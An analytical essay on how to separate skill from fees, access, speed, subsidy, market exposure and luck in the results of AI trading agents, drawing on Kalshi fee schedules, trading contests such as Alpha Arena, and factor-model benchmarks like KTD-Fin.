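# Separating skill from structural advantage in the results of deployed AI agents

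## What a deployed agent's result is made of

A deployed AI agent is software that takes economic actions with real money and without a person approving each step. Such agents trade securities, take positions in prediction markets, bid for advertising space and sell goods. Their owners mostly judge them by results, which depend partly on how well the agent decides and partly on circumstances that would have helped or hurt any agent in its place. These circumstances include the fees it pays, the information it receives, how soon it can act and whether somebody subsidises it.

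People disagree about how to divide the credit for an agent's result. Some treat profit in a live market as the best available test of an agent. Others count as skill only what remains after adjusting for everything else, and still others credit the whole system (model, software, data and commercial terms together). Much of the evidence comes from automated systems other than language models, mainly high-frequency trading programs, and may not apply to agents built on language models.

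### A one-cent edge on Kalshi

Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange for contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of about 50%. Every trade has a maker, who posts an order, and a taker, who accepts it. Kalshi charges the taker 0.07 × p × (1 − p) dollars per contract, where p is the price in dollars. It does not always charge the maker, but when it does, the fee is usually a quarter of the taker's. InGame (2026), a news site that covers betting, last checked both rates on 1 September 2026.

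Suppose an agent pays 50 cents for a contract whose true chance of paying out is 51%. Its forecast is worth 1 cent per contract before fees. The taker fee at that price is 1.75 cents (0.07 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $0.0175), so as a taker the agent loses 0.75 cents on average. With the same forecast, as a maker it pays a fee of 0.44 cents and gains 0.56 cents on average.

An agent's average result changes with the fees it pays. Kalshi's *Fees* page mentions maker fees only for some markets, and the standard schedule in *Series Fee Changes*, documentation from the data provider Allium, has no maker fee. InGame also lists a half-rate taker fee for Kalshi's stock-index markets, the fees of the rival exchange Polymarket US, and those of Robinhood, a brokerage app that uses Kalshi's exchange but does not let customers post orders. These terms give the following averages for the same 1-cent edge at 50 cents.

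| Position | Fee per contract (cents) | Average result (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood customer | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Kalshi taker | 1.75 | −0.75 |
| Polymarket US taker | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Kalshi taker, stock-index market | 0.88 | +0.13 |
| Kalshi maker, market with the usual maker fee | 0.44 | +0.56 |
| Kalshi maker, market without a maker fee | 0 | +1.00 |
| Polymarket US maker | rebate of 0.31 | +1.31 |

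The terms also change over time. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reports that Kalshi charged makers nothing until after April 2025. Kalshi then charged a flat 0.25 cents in some markets before adopting the present formula, InGame reported. A 1-cent edge would have shrunk to 0.75 cents and then to 0.56 cents, even if the agent's code never changed. Kalshi can also override the fee for a single event, according to its technical page *Get Event Fee Changes*, so anyone auditing an agent's record needs the fee in force at each trade.

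The maker's gain of 0.56 cents rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the order fills. Bürgi and colleagues point out that a trader who holds out for a better price may find nobody to accept it, and an unfilled order earns nothing however good the forecast. The second is that orders fill at random, but they tend to fill when the maker is wrong. Someone who already knows the outcome will accept a maker's offer only on the winning side, and the maker then loses the full 50 cents. If ordinary fills bring 1 cent and every fill costs 0.44 cents in fees, one such trade in about ninety wipes out the profit.

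Economists call this problem adverse selection. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) studies it using 41.6 million Kalshi trades and gives the maker's break-even condition as s + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ. Here α is the share of trades from informed traders, ℓ is the maker's loss on each contract sold to them, σ is the gain on each contract traded with everyone else, and s is what the maker earns from the gap between buying and selling prices. A low fee does little to help a maker break even if α is high.

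### Exposure, structural advantage, skill and luck

It helps to split a result into four parts.

Market exposure is the part that comes from holding classes of assets that rose or fell together. An agent that bought shares in a year when most shares rose made money that an index fund would also have made. Finance researchers estimate this part with factor models, which compare an agent's returns with those of broad groups of assets. Similarly, Bartlett and O'Hara found that in Kalshi prediction markets about a single company or person, YES contracts cost more than they were worth at every price level, so an agent holding NO contracts in all of those markets could profit without knowing anything about the events.

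Structural advantage is a benefit from the agent's position that another agent in the same position would also get. Skill is the part of the result that comes from the agent's decisions and would be lost if a competent standard agent took its place. Luck is the difference between the actual result and the average result the same decisions would have produced.

The split can be written out. Let R be the actual result of agent a in position s. Let b be a competent standard agent and s₀ an ordinary position, and let V be the average result that an agent could expect in a position, given how the market as a whole moved. Then

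R = V(b, s₀) + [V(b, s) − V(b, s₀)] + [V(a, s) − V(b, s)] + [R − V(a, s)].

A standard agent in an ordinary position can expect to earn roughly the market return, less ordinary costs, so the first term represents exposure. The brackets represent structural advantage, skill and luck, in that order. The terms cancel, so the sum always equals R, but an observer sees only R, not the separate terms.

If the ordinary position for the Kalshi maker is one where an agent can only accept orders at the taker rate, and the standard agent has no forecasting edge, the maker's expected result is 0.56 cents per contract: −1.75 of ordinary cost, plus 1.31 from the lower fee and 1.00 of skill. Luck has a much larger effect on any single contract, where the agent either gains 49.56 cents or loses 50.44. The agent would need about 10,000 contracts on unrelated events before a 1-cent edge was two standard errors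 above zero.

Posting an order is a decision for a Kalshi customer, though a Robinhood customer's agent does not have the choice. Even for the Kalshi customer, the 1.31 cents often should not count as skill, because a competent standard agent would also have read the fee schedule and would often post orders too. In those cases, swapping the agents loses nothing.

### Fees, access, speed and subsidy

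Structural advantages come in four kinds, and each of them can also work against an agent.

Fees are the easiest to see. O'Boyle (2026) reported in February that Kalshi would offer fee rebates to sportsbooks that hedge their risks on the exchange in single orders of at least 300,000 contracts. An agent trading for such a firm pays less than an identical agent trading for anyone else. The Robinhood customer in the table pays fees high enough to turn a good forecast into a loss.

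Privileged access means information or permissions that other participants lack. Before the Super Bowl in February 2026, Kalshi listed a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend. Bartlett and O'Hara recount from press reports that a relative mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, members of the fraternity bought NO, and the YES price fell from roughly 70 cents to 30. An agent with that tip would have needed no forecasting ability to profit. An agent quoting prices without it would have lost on those trades, though makers in that market still finished $29,274 ahead because uninformed buyers of YES lost more than the informed traders won. Special permissions can also come with obligations. Kalshi gives its designated market makers reduced fees and adjusted position limits, but they must quote prices on both sides of the market, which could oblige them to trade when others would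 withdraw.

Speed matters because anyone can accept a posted order, including traders who have seen newer information. An agent's latency is the delay between an event and the agent's action on it. *Who Aggregates Information?*, a 2026 study of prediction-market order books, cites evidence from five-minute Polymarket contracts that makers, the traders who post orders, sharply cut the amount they offer when the outcome is still open near the close, to avoid a late shock that could flip the result. The study treats this as a normal defence against traders with newer information. A maker that can cancel within seconds escapes the shock, but one that acts every few minutes leaves its order standing, even if its forecast was sound when it posted.

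A subsidy is money that an agent receives however good or bad its decisions are. *Kalshi Files a Deposit and Trading Rewards Programme Worth Up to $5,000* (Tupikova, 2026) describes bonus credits that Kalshi can target by account age, inactivity and location. Two agents could make the same trades and finish with different balances because one account was older. Subsidies can also go to an agent's rivals. Kalshi pays some ordinary members for posting useful orders and excludes designated market makers from that scheme.

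An observer can sometimes rule out a subsidy. The makers in *Who Aggregates Information?* received no rebate, so their profits cannot have been a payment from the exchange. However, they still had a structural advantage, because they paid no fee while takers paid 1.8%.

### What a replacement would have earned

When skill is defined by comparison with a replacement, the same profit can be a poor result in one market and a good one in another. In Kalshi's markets on single companies or people, makers earned an average of 1.91 cents per contract, according to Bartlett and O'Hara, mostly because takers overpaid for YES. A maker there "need not forecast any single outcome better than the market" to do well. An agent that earned 1.5 cents per contract in those markets would have made a profit but done worse than the average maker. In markets on broad quantities such as inflation or stock indices,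 where makers averaged 0.82 cents, the same 1.5 cents would be well above average.

Arora and Malpani (2026) came close to running the replacement test directly in *PredictionMarketBench*. They replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026 and put three agents through them in turn, each with $1,000 per event and a chance to act every five minutes. One agent was a language model, gpt-4.1-nano. Another used Bollinger Bands, a simple rule that buys when the price is unusually far below its recent average and sells when it is unusually far above. The third traded at random. The rule-based agent made $66.68, the random agent lost $5.13 and the language model lost $110.62.

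Measured against the simple rule, the language model's skill is therefore about −$177. That figure is uncertain because one volatile Bitcoin event produced $64.10 of the rule's profit, nearly all of it, and one event is little evidence of what the rule would earn on average. The language model lost more than the random agent in total but less per contract, about 5.3 cents on each of 2,077 contracts compared with about 6.2 cents on each of 83. Arora and Malpani attribute the random agent's small loss mainly to how little it traded. The language model was also small and is now old, and a replay cannot show how other traders would have reacted to its orders. The experiment does establish that "competent standard agent" needs a precise definition before anyone can measure skill against it.

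Live markets rarely allow even this much. Nobody can rerun a market with a different agent, and a firm is unlikely to give a rival's agent its fee terms and data feeds for a month. If it did, the new agent's orders would move prices that the old agent's orders had not. On Kalshi, outsiders cannot even follow one agent from trade to trade, because the public data does not identify accounts across markets.

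The missing quantity is a counterfactual: what would have happened if one thing, such as the agent or the fee, had been different. Comparing different traders is a poor substitute. Bürgi and colleagues found that the average return on Kalshi contracts up to April 2025 was −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers. Traders choose their side, so the gap of nearly 22 points is not what a taker would have saved by posting orders instead. In Bürgi and colleagues' model, takers hold more extreme beliefs and would rather pay a high price than risk missing the trade. They would keep many of those beliefs if they became makers.

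A natural experiment gets closer. Somebody changes one factor for some participants, for reasons unrelated to the study, and the change reveals that factor's effect. On 21 August 2026 Kalshi began charging makers on parlays, which are bundles of outcomes that pay only if all of them happen. Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*, reports that the new fee is half the taker rate and that parlays of uncorrelated National Football League outcomes remain exempt. An analyst could estimate the fee's effect by subtracting the change in makers' profits on exempt parlays from the change on parlays that now carry the fee.

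That reading assumes the two groups would have moved alike without the fee, and there is reason to doubt this. The football season was about to bring a surge of trading to the exempt group. Uncorrelated parlays are also easier to price, which Tupikova interprets as part of why Kalshi exempted them. Polymarket US opened its own parlays to the public on the same day and may have drawn customers from either group. A fee change is good evidence about skill only to the extent that an analyst can account for complications like these.

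### Who has to assign credit

Several groups need some version of this split for different purposes. An owner deciding how much capital to give an agent can accept a profit that is mostly structural, provided that the fee terms last and also apply to larger trades. A buyer of the same agent usually cannot, because the seller's rebates and data feeds may not come with the software. Regulators care about the source of an advantage because profit from a leaked secret calls for a different response from profit from better forecasts. People who evaluate what AI systems can do want only the skill term, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. For example, the Kalshi taker who loses 0.75 cents a contract forecasts better than the market, but an evaluator who looked only at the account balance would conclude the opposite.

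## The view that profit in a live market is the best test of skill

The simplest way to judge an agent's skill is by its profit. Suleyman (2023), now head of AI at Microsoft, proposed a well-known test of this kind in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. He would give an AI $100,000 and tell it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns, though a person would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman thought language models had nearly passed the original Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and he wanted to measure what a system can achieve instead. Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reported in January that Suleyman still favours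 the test but now requires the AI to make the money legally.

*Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* makes the fullest case for using financial markets in this way. In it, the US research lab Nof1 explains why it built a trading contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1 argues that fixed tests "are quickly absorbed into training corpora", and that many models then score highly because they have memorised the answers. It proposes instead to "test decision making capabilities in real-world, dynamic, competitive environments".

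Memorisation is also a problem when testing trading strategies. Firms usually test a strategy on past prices, but a language model may have learned about those prices in training. ThinkAdvisor (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, gives the example of a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, when its training data already covers that month. Live trading avoids this problem because future prices can't be in the training data.

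Nof1 also insisted on real money, arguing that simulated trading misses adverse selection and problems with carrying out orders. At the launch of a later round, Nof1's founder Jay Azhang said, "Most AI benchmarks test knowledge, our goal is to test judgement" (ForkLog, *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*, 2025).

This is a good argument against fixed tests, since agents can't memorise the answers in a live market. But their profits can still come from luck or market exposure, and both seem to have had a large effect on the results in Alpha Arena.

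### Alpha Arena's first season

In the first season, which ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and let the holder bet on a rise (a long position) or a fall (a short position), usually with leverage. At a leverage of 10, the position is worth ten times the money behind it, so a 1% price move gains or loses 10% of that money.

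Every two or three minutes, Nof1's software sent each model the same instructions, along with recent prices, trading volumes, technical indicators and the state of its account. The model replied with an order to buy, sell short, hold or close, and chose the size and leverage. It received no news and no history of its earlier decisions. Leverage could not exceed 20 times, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of the contest.

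ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances that Azhang shared, but the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* imply different balances for the four losing models.

| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance implied by Protos |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
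| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

Neither outlet explains the gap. Both put Qwen3 Max first and GPT-5 last, but they disagree on whether Gemini or Grok came fourth.

In trial runs before the season, the models traded too often and took small gains that fees erased. Nof1 rewrote the prompt to require an exit plan for each trade, encourage fewer and larger positions, and tie position size to the model's stated confidence. It also introduced leverage. Gemini still made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, between 23% and 29% of its loss, depending on which balance is right. Qwen3 Max made only 43 trades but paid more, $1,654, because fees rise with position size and it tended to take the largest positions. Without fees it would have gained about $3,900 instead of $2,200.

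In the Kalshi example, the fee depended on the agent's position. Here all six models traded on the same terms, so they paid different amounts because of their own decisions, and an evaluator can fairly count those costs against them.

The revised prompt probably made the ranking noisier, though, because each position has more influence on the final balance when positions are fewer and larger. Protos reported that between 25% and 30% of each model's trades made money, so Qwen3 Max's first place depended on about a dozen profitable trades.

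### Whether the rankings held

Nof1 ran one more round, Season 1.5, for two weeks until 3 December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology stocks. Each model had $10,000 in each of four simultaneous contests. The baseline contest added news and memory, another stressed preserving capital, a third showed each model its rivals' results, and the last required high leverage.

ThinkAdvisor reported that the models together lost about a third of the $320,000 and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 won. Sina reports that it returned 34.59% in the contest where models could see their rivals' results and 12.11% over all four contests, so it averaged about 4.6% in the other three. It made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt.

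The first season's two winners did badly. If the website Aigazine's figures are right, Qwen3 Max had $5,953 and DeepSeek had $5,940 shortly after the close. GPT-5.1, the successor to the model that had come last, was second with $8,912.

We would expect a reversal like this if luck and market direction had decided the first season, but it does not prove that they did. The assets had changed and the models had more information, so an ability to trade coins from price data alone may not have carried over. Either way, anyone who chose a model by the first ranking would have lost about 40%. The losses are more informative than the wins. With 26 of 32 results negative, it seems unlikely that models of late 2025 had an edge large enough to cover their costs in this setting. However, the 32 results are far from independent, since they all come from the same few stocks over the same two weeks.

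Nobody can yet say how newer models would rank. Sina reported on 27 November 2026 that Season 2 had not started. SUI Group, an investor in Nof1, says the lab plans to develop its own models for that season, so the next results may be of little use for judging whether the rankings of public models persist.

### LiveTradeBench

Yu, Li and You (2025) shared Nof1's objection to fixed tests and historical data, but their *LiveTradeBench* did not use real money, so the models it tested are not deployed agents in the strict sense. Their software sends live prices and news to a model, which replies with the percentage of its portfolio to hold in each asset. The software then calculates what that portfolio would have earned. It ignores fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, which probably overstates the returns of models that trade often.

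Yu and colleagues ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. Each model managed two portfolios, one of fifteen large US stocks and one of contracts from ten Polymarket prediction markets. Models could keep part of either portfolio in cash but could not sell short.

The main result compares models' returns with their scores on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The rank correlation was 0.054 for stocks and −0.38 for Polymarket. Yu and colleagues conclude that live trading measures something that general benchmarks miss. These correlations are equally consistent with returns over 50 days being mostly noise. With 21 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.44 in either direction to pass the usual 5% significance test, and neither does. Results in the two markets were also almost unrelated, though one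 would expect at least some relationship if trading returns measured a single general ability. GPT-4.1 had the best return on stocks, 6.25%, and lost 33.69% on Polymarket.

All 21 models made money on stocks, while only four made money on Polymarket. The stock portfolios could only bet on rising prices, so the most likely reason every model profited is that prices rose. The results table omits the return from simply holding the fifteen stocks, so it does not show whether any model did better.

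Yu and colleagues checked whether the models were guessing by recalculating the returns as if each model had held its portfolio from a few days earlier. If daily decisions responded to real information, the old portfolios should do worse. On Polymarket, they did worse by about 2%. In stocks, portfolios that were two days out of date earned 0.03% more than current ones. This test is better evidence about skill than the returns are, because it compares each model with itself in the same market. It suggests that fresh decisions had some value on Polymarket, where most models lost money, and almost none in stocks, where all of them made money.

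### Demsetz and the meaning of high profits

Economists debated whether profit reveals ability long before trading agents existed. Researchers had found that industries dominated by a few large firms were more profitable, and many concluded that these firms avoided competing on price. Demsetz (1973) argued in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* that a firm that finds a cheaper way to produce, or makes a better product, earns more and takes customers from its rivals, so its industry becomes both concentrated and profitable without collusion.

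The two explanations make different predictions about small firms. If large firms keep the price high, small firms in the same industry can sell at that price and should profit too. Demsetz found that small firms in concentrated industries earned no more than small firms elsewhere. He also found that large firms had lower costs than their smaller rivals only in concentrated industries, according to the Fraser Institute's *Does the High Market Share of a Few Companies Imply Market Power?* (2023), a sympathetic account.

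Defenders of the market-power explanation answered with evidence on prices. Lower costs should not make goods more expensive, so if prices rise with concentration, lower costs cannot be the full explanation. *Price Concentration Studies* quotes John Connor, who wrote in 1990 that the relationship was "uniformly positive" and tended to dismiss the efficiency hypothesis "as empirically groundless". That dismissal goes too far, since a firm with a better product can also charge more for it. *Market Structure and Profits, Market Power and Cournot* makes the opposite complaint, that Chicago School economists could attribute any such correlation to superior performance. In *The Gains and Losses From Industrial Concentration*, Peltzman (1977) had tried to separate the two effects, and found that cost effects dominated but price effects were "not absent".

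Profit figures alone could not show which side was right, because both sides expected the same profits. Economists also needed data on costs, prices and smaller rivals. Even if Demsetz was right, his concept of efficiency is broader than skill as defined here. Part of a large firm's cost advantage can come from its scale, and any competent firm of the same size would have the same benefit. Similarly, any competent agent would have lower costs if its owner traded enough to qualify for a volume discount.

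### What a shared arena equalises

An arena avoids much of this dispute by putting every agent in the same position. In the notation used earlier, subtracting the result of model a₂ from that of model a₁ gives

R₁ − R₂ = [V(a₁, s) − V(a₂, s)] + [luck₁ − luck₂].

Models in an arena trade on the same terms, so fee rates, data feeds and access cannot explain why one earns more than another. Speed can explain little of the difference, since Alpha Arena's models acted at intervals of minutes. An arena is therefore much better evidence of skill than a comparison of traders who chose their own terms.

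Differences in exposure remain in the first bracket. V is the average result given how the market moved, so the bracket favours a model that habitually bets on rising prices whenever prices rise. One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's trades, which Nof1 published in full, shows the size of the effect. On 19 October the model bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 per coin, a $67,000 position in an account worth about $10,300. Bitcoin rose 2.8% overnight to the model's target of $111,000, and the position closed automatically with a gain of roughly $1,840, or 18% of the account. A program that always held bitcoin with the same leverage would have gained the same amount. Just before the close, Claude's three positions were all long and together worth 7.4 times its account, so a 1% fall in all three coins would have cost it 7.4% of the account. Sina notes that the season had no bitcoin benchmark and that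 Nof1 intends to include simple strategies, such as buying and holding, in future contests.

Luck can also explain a profit. On 27 October, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage and frequency, and it matched the leading model's profit in about 10% of cases. If that figure applies to a single random trader, six independent random traders would have about a 47% chance of producing at least one such result. A week later most of the gains had gone, and Ross judged that none of the models had done better than random trading.

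Every arena also has a winner, which attracts most of the attention. ThinkAdvisor reported that the blog Flat Circle compared eleven trading arenas and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two of them.

Suleyman's test has a similar weakness. A gambler making fair bets has up to a one in ten chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million before going broke, so among ten gambling agents, at least one could succeed about 65% of the time. The 2023 version guards against this by requiring a retail business, but the short version that Agarwal quotes omits that requirement.

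Identical terms may also suit some models better than others. In Nof1's trials, several models misread price lists that ran from newest to oldest, even when the prompt explained the order, so Nof1 had to reverse the lists. In the first season, Nof1 ran every model except Qwen3 Max with extended reasoning. AI Street's *Benchmarking AI Agents in Live Markets* reports that early results in Agent Market Arena, a similar benchmark, depended more on the agent's design than on the model.

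Most deployed agents do not compete on equal terms. Their rivals pay different fees and see different data, so comparing their profits does not cancel out the structural part. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, told Bloomberg that an agent moved from one of these arenas to a high-end hedge fund should perform better, because arenas limit access to proprietary research and execute orders less well. The agent would earn more without being any better at trading.

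## The view that only what remains after adjustment is skill

Investors have long faced the same difficulty in judging mutual fund managers. Finance researchers use factor models to estimate what a portfolio would have earned from its exposures alone, subtract that from what it earned, and call the remainder alpha. People who take this view count only alpha as skill, and only when it is too large for luck to explain.

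Subtracting exposure leaves structural advantage, skill and luck mixed together, so alpha measures skill only if the agent has no structural advantage and its luck has averaged out.

### Calculating alpha

Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945–1964*, compared 115 funds with the stock market as a whole. The method fits a straight line to the returns:

r − f = α + β(m − f) + ε

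Here r is the portfolio's return in a given period, m is the market's return, and f is the return on Treasury bills, which carry almost no risk. The slope β is the share of each market move that shows up in the portfolio's return, so a portfolio with a β of 0.8 tends to rise 0.8% when the market rises 1%. The intercept α is the average return beyond that share, and ε is leftover variation that averages zero. Jensen's funds had an average α of −1.1% a year after expenses, so their investors would have done better with a mix of the market and Treasury bills.

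A portfolio can also gain from holding a kind of share that happened to do well. *Common Risk Factors in the Returns on Stocks and Bonds* (Fama and French, 1993) added factors for company size and for how cheap a share is relative to the company's book value. *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) added momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. Each factor is the return on one group of shares minus the return on another, a difference an investor could earn by following a fixed rule.

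Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, applies a four-factor version to language-model agents:

r − f = α + b₁·Market + b₂·Size + b₃·Growth + b₄·Momentum + ε

Each factor is the difference between two returns. Market is an S&P 500 index fund minus Treasury bills, Size is small companies minus that fund, and Growth is the Nasdaq 100 minus that fund. Momentum is the best-performing third of the benchmark's stocks minus the worst-performing third, ranked by their returns from six months to one month before. The loadings b₁ to b₄ measure how strongly the agent's returns moved with each factor.

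Suppose an agent made 20% in a year when Treasury bills paid 4%, leaving 16 percentage points to explain. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Part of the return | Factor's return (%) | Agent's loading | Contribution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 15 | 0.80 | 12.0 |
| Size | −4 | −0.25 | 1.0 |
| Growth | 6 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| Momentum | 5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Alpha | | | 0.7 |
| Total above Treasury bills | | | 16.0 |

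Adjusting only for the market, with the same loading of 0.8, would have given an alpha of 4%. Most of that came from favouring large, fast-growing companies in a year when they outperformed.

### KTD-Fin

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) introduces KTD-Fin, a benchmark that applies this kind of adjustment to ten language-model agents. It replays trading in the 300 mainland Chinese companies of the CSI300 index from 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2026. Each agent starts with 1 million yuan and can't sell short. It pays 0.05% to buy and 0.15% to sell, and sees only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them.

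The models might have memorized how these shares performed, so the software replaces each ticker with an alias such as asset_0006 and each date with a day number. It also translates the agent's data requests in both directions, so a real name never reaches the model. To test the masking, Zhu and colleagues showed the same masked data to ten language models and asked them to identify the stock and the date in 200 cases. The best model had the right stock among its five guesses in 10.2% of cases. None identified both the stock and the date (to within seven trading days) in more than 1.5% of cases.

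KTD-Fin works out exposures from what an agent holds, whereas Wang's regression infers them from how its returns move. Every day, Zhu and colleagues fit this equation across all the stocks:

rᵢ = f₀ + Σₖ xᵢₖλₖ + εᵢ

Here f₀ is the return common to all stocks that day, xᵢₖ is stock i's exposure to style k, measured the day before, and λₖ is the return to that style. The nine styles cover momentum, volatility, liquidity and similar traits. The residual εᵢ is the part of the return specific to the stock, and an agent's selection alpha is the sum of these residuals weighted by its holdings. Suppose a stock rises 3% on a day when the common return is 1%. If its momentum exposure is 1.5 and the return to momentum is 0.8%, style accounts for another 1.2% and the residual is 0.8%. An agent with a tenth of its money in the stock gains 0.08% of selection alpha from it.

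The table gives the results in per cent. The first column of figures is the return of each model's median run. The other columns are averages over runs, which is why the two returns differ.

| Model | Return, median run | Return, average | Common | Style | Selection alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8 | 51.8 | 35.0 | 16.6 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3 | 70.3 | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 |
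| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0 | 53.3 | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3 | 48.6 | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9 | 33.3 | 29.5 | 17.5 | −13.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3 | 36.9 | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3 | 23.4 | 38.3 | 23.6 | −38.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.4 | 18.6 | 38.5 | 23.1 | −43.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6 | 5.1 | 39.5 | 27.5 | −61.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2 | −23.7 | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 |

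The index rose 36.9% over the period, and five models beat it in their median runs. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a selection alpha above zero, and it was barely above. Style tilts added between 11.8% and 29.2% for every agent, including the one that lost money. The agents tended to hold volatile shares that had recently moved a lot, and such shares did well over these two years.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ranking by alpha "diverges sharply" from ranking by return. GPT-5.5 is the clearest case, second by median return and sixth by alpha. However, the same four models come last in both rankings, in the same order, and the rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.83. It rises to 0.95 if both rankings use average returns, because GPT-5.5 then comes fifth by return. Much of its fall therefore reflects the difference between its median and average returns. The adjustment changes the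 verdict on the leading models, from beating the market to picking stocks about as well as chance or worse, much more than it changes the models' order.

The four models with the worst alphas also traded the most, with annual turnover of 73 to 101 times their portfolios, compared with 14 to 44 times for the rest. Selling one stock to buy another costs 0.2% of the amount moved. If the attribution uses returns net of those costs, part of what looks like bad stock picking comes from trading too often. The agents would still have caused those losses, but a builder could fix the problem by limiting their trading.

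Zhu and colleagues also ran eighteen conventional machine-learning models under the same trading rules, which gives a rough idea of what a competent standard agent would have earned. At least four of them made more than every language model except Qwen3.6-Plus, and the best returned 86.6%, slightly more than Qwen3.6-Plus.

### Wang's 91 runs

Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, followed in November 2026. It covers 56 large US companies in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and 2026 up to 11 November. An agent starts with $100,000 and makes decisions after every fifth trading day. It receives prices, indicators and recent headlines, and can hold up to ten stocks.

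Wang analysed 91 runs of six small and mid-size models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.2 3B. Neither Wang nor Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, so a stronger model might pick stocks better than any they tested.

No run had a significant alpha. The largest t-statistic in either direction (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 1.79, and researchers usually look for at least 2. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, market and style exposure made up 78% of the return when Wang added up the sizes of all the parts, counting losses as positive amounts. The same calculation gives 96% in the invented example above.

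Alpha from one year of returns is noisy, so Wang also checked individual decisions. For each purchase or sale, Wang swapped the stock for a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill would be at the 50th percentile of these random choices on average, and the agents were at the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while luck alone would put four or five in each group. The same test on whole portfolios put the agents at the 48th percentile. Wang's test is similar to the replacement test described earlier, but the replacement here chooses at random within a sector, which is a low standard for a "competent" agent.

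In a further experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded each period again, once with no news and once with each headline attached to the wrong company. Returns changed by −0.3 points on average without news (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7) and by −2.2 points with the wrong company's news (−5.3 to +1.1). These intervals are too wide to rule out a useful benefit from reading the news. In the more precise per-decision estimates, however, the agents' trades did slightly better over the next five days without correct headlines, by 0.09 and 0.15 points, though neither difference is significant. The agents were using the news, since they gave it as their reason for 29% of decisions in the ordinary runs.

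A simple trend-following rule returned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any agent. The 2020 figure makes the rule look better than it is, because Wang's list consists of companies that are large today. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1% that year, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund.

### How long a record has to be

The standard test for luck asks whether an average return is large compared with its uncertainty. Let μ be an agent's average annual return above Treasury bills and σ the volatility of its annual returns. The Sharpe ratio is μ/σ. After T years, the standard error of the average is σ/√T, which gives

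t ≈ μ ÷ (σ/√T) = Sharpe ratio × √T.

An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would please most investors, therefore needs about four years to reach a t of 2. An agent with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen years, and one with a ratio of 2 needs a year. These figures are optimistic, because an agent whose expected t is 2 has only about an even chance of reaching that threshold. For an 80% chance, an agent with a ratio of 1 needs nearly eight years.

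The same formula works for alpha if σ is the volatility of the returns that the factors don't explain. In Wang's data, the median standard error of one year's alpha was 7.2 points. An agent that truly earned 5% a year beyond its exposures, an excellent result, would need about eight years to show it. So one would expect even a fairly good agent to show no significant alpha in any one run. The average over all 91 runs is much stronger evidence, but it combines six models and could hide one good one.

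Zhu and colleagues' attribution table has no standard errors. If the stock-specific part of an agent's return had a volatility of 10% a year, its selection alpha over the whole period would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The alphas of the six best models, which range from +0.2% to −14.9%, would then be within about one standard error of zero. The losses of the bottom four would be too large to explain by bad luck.

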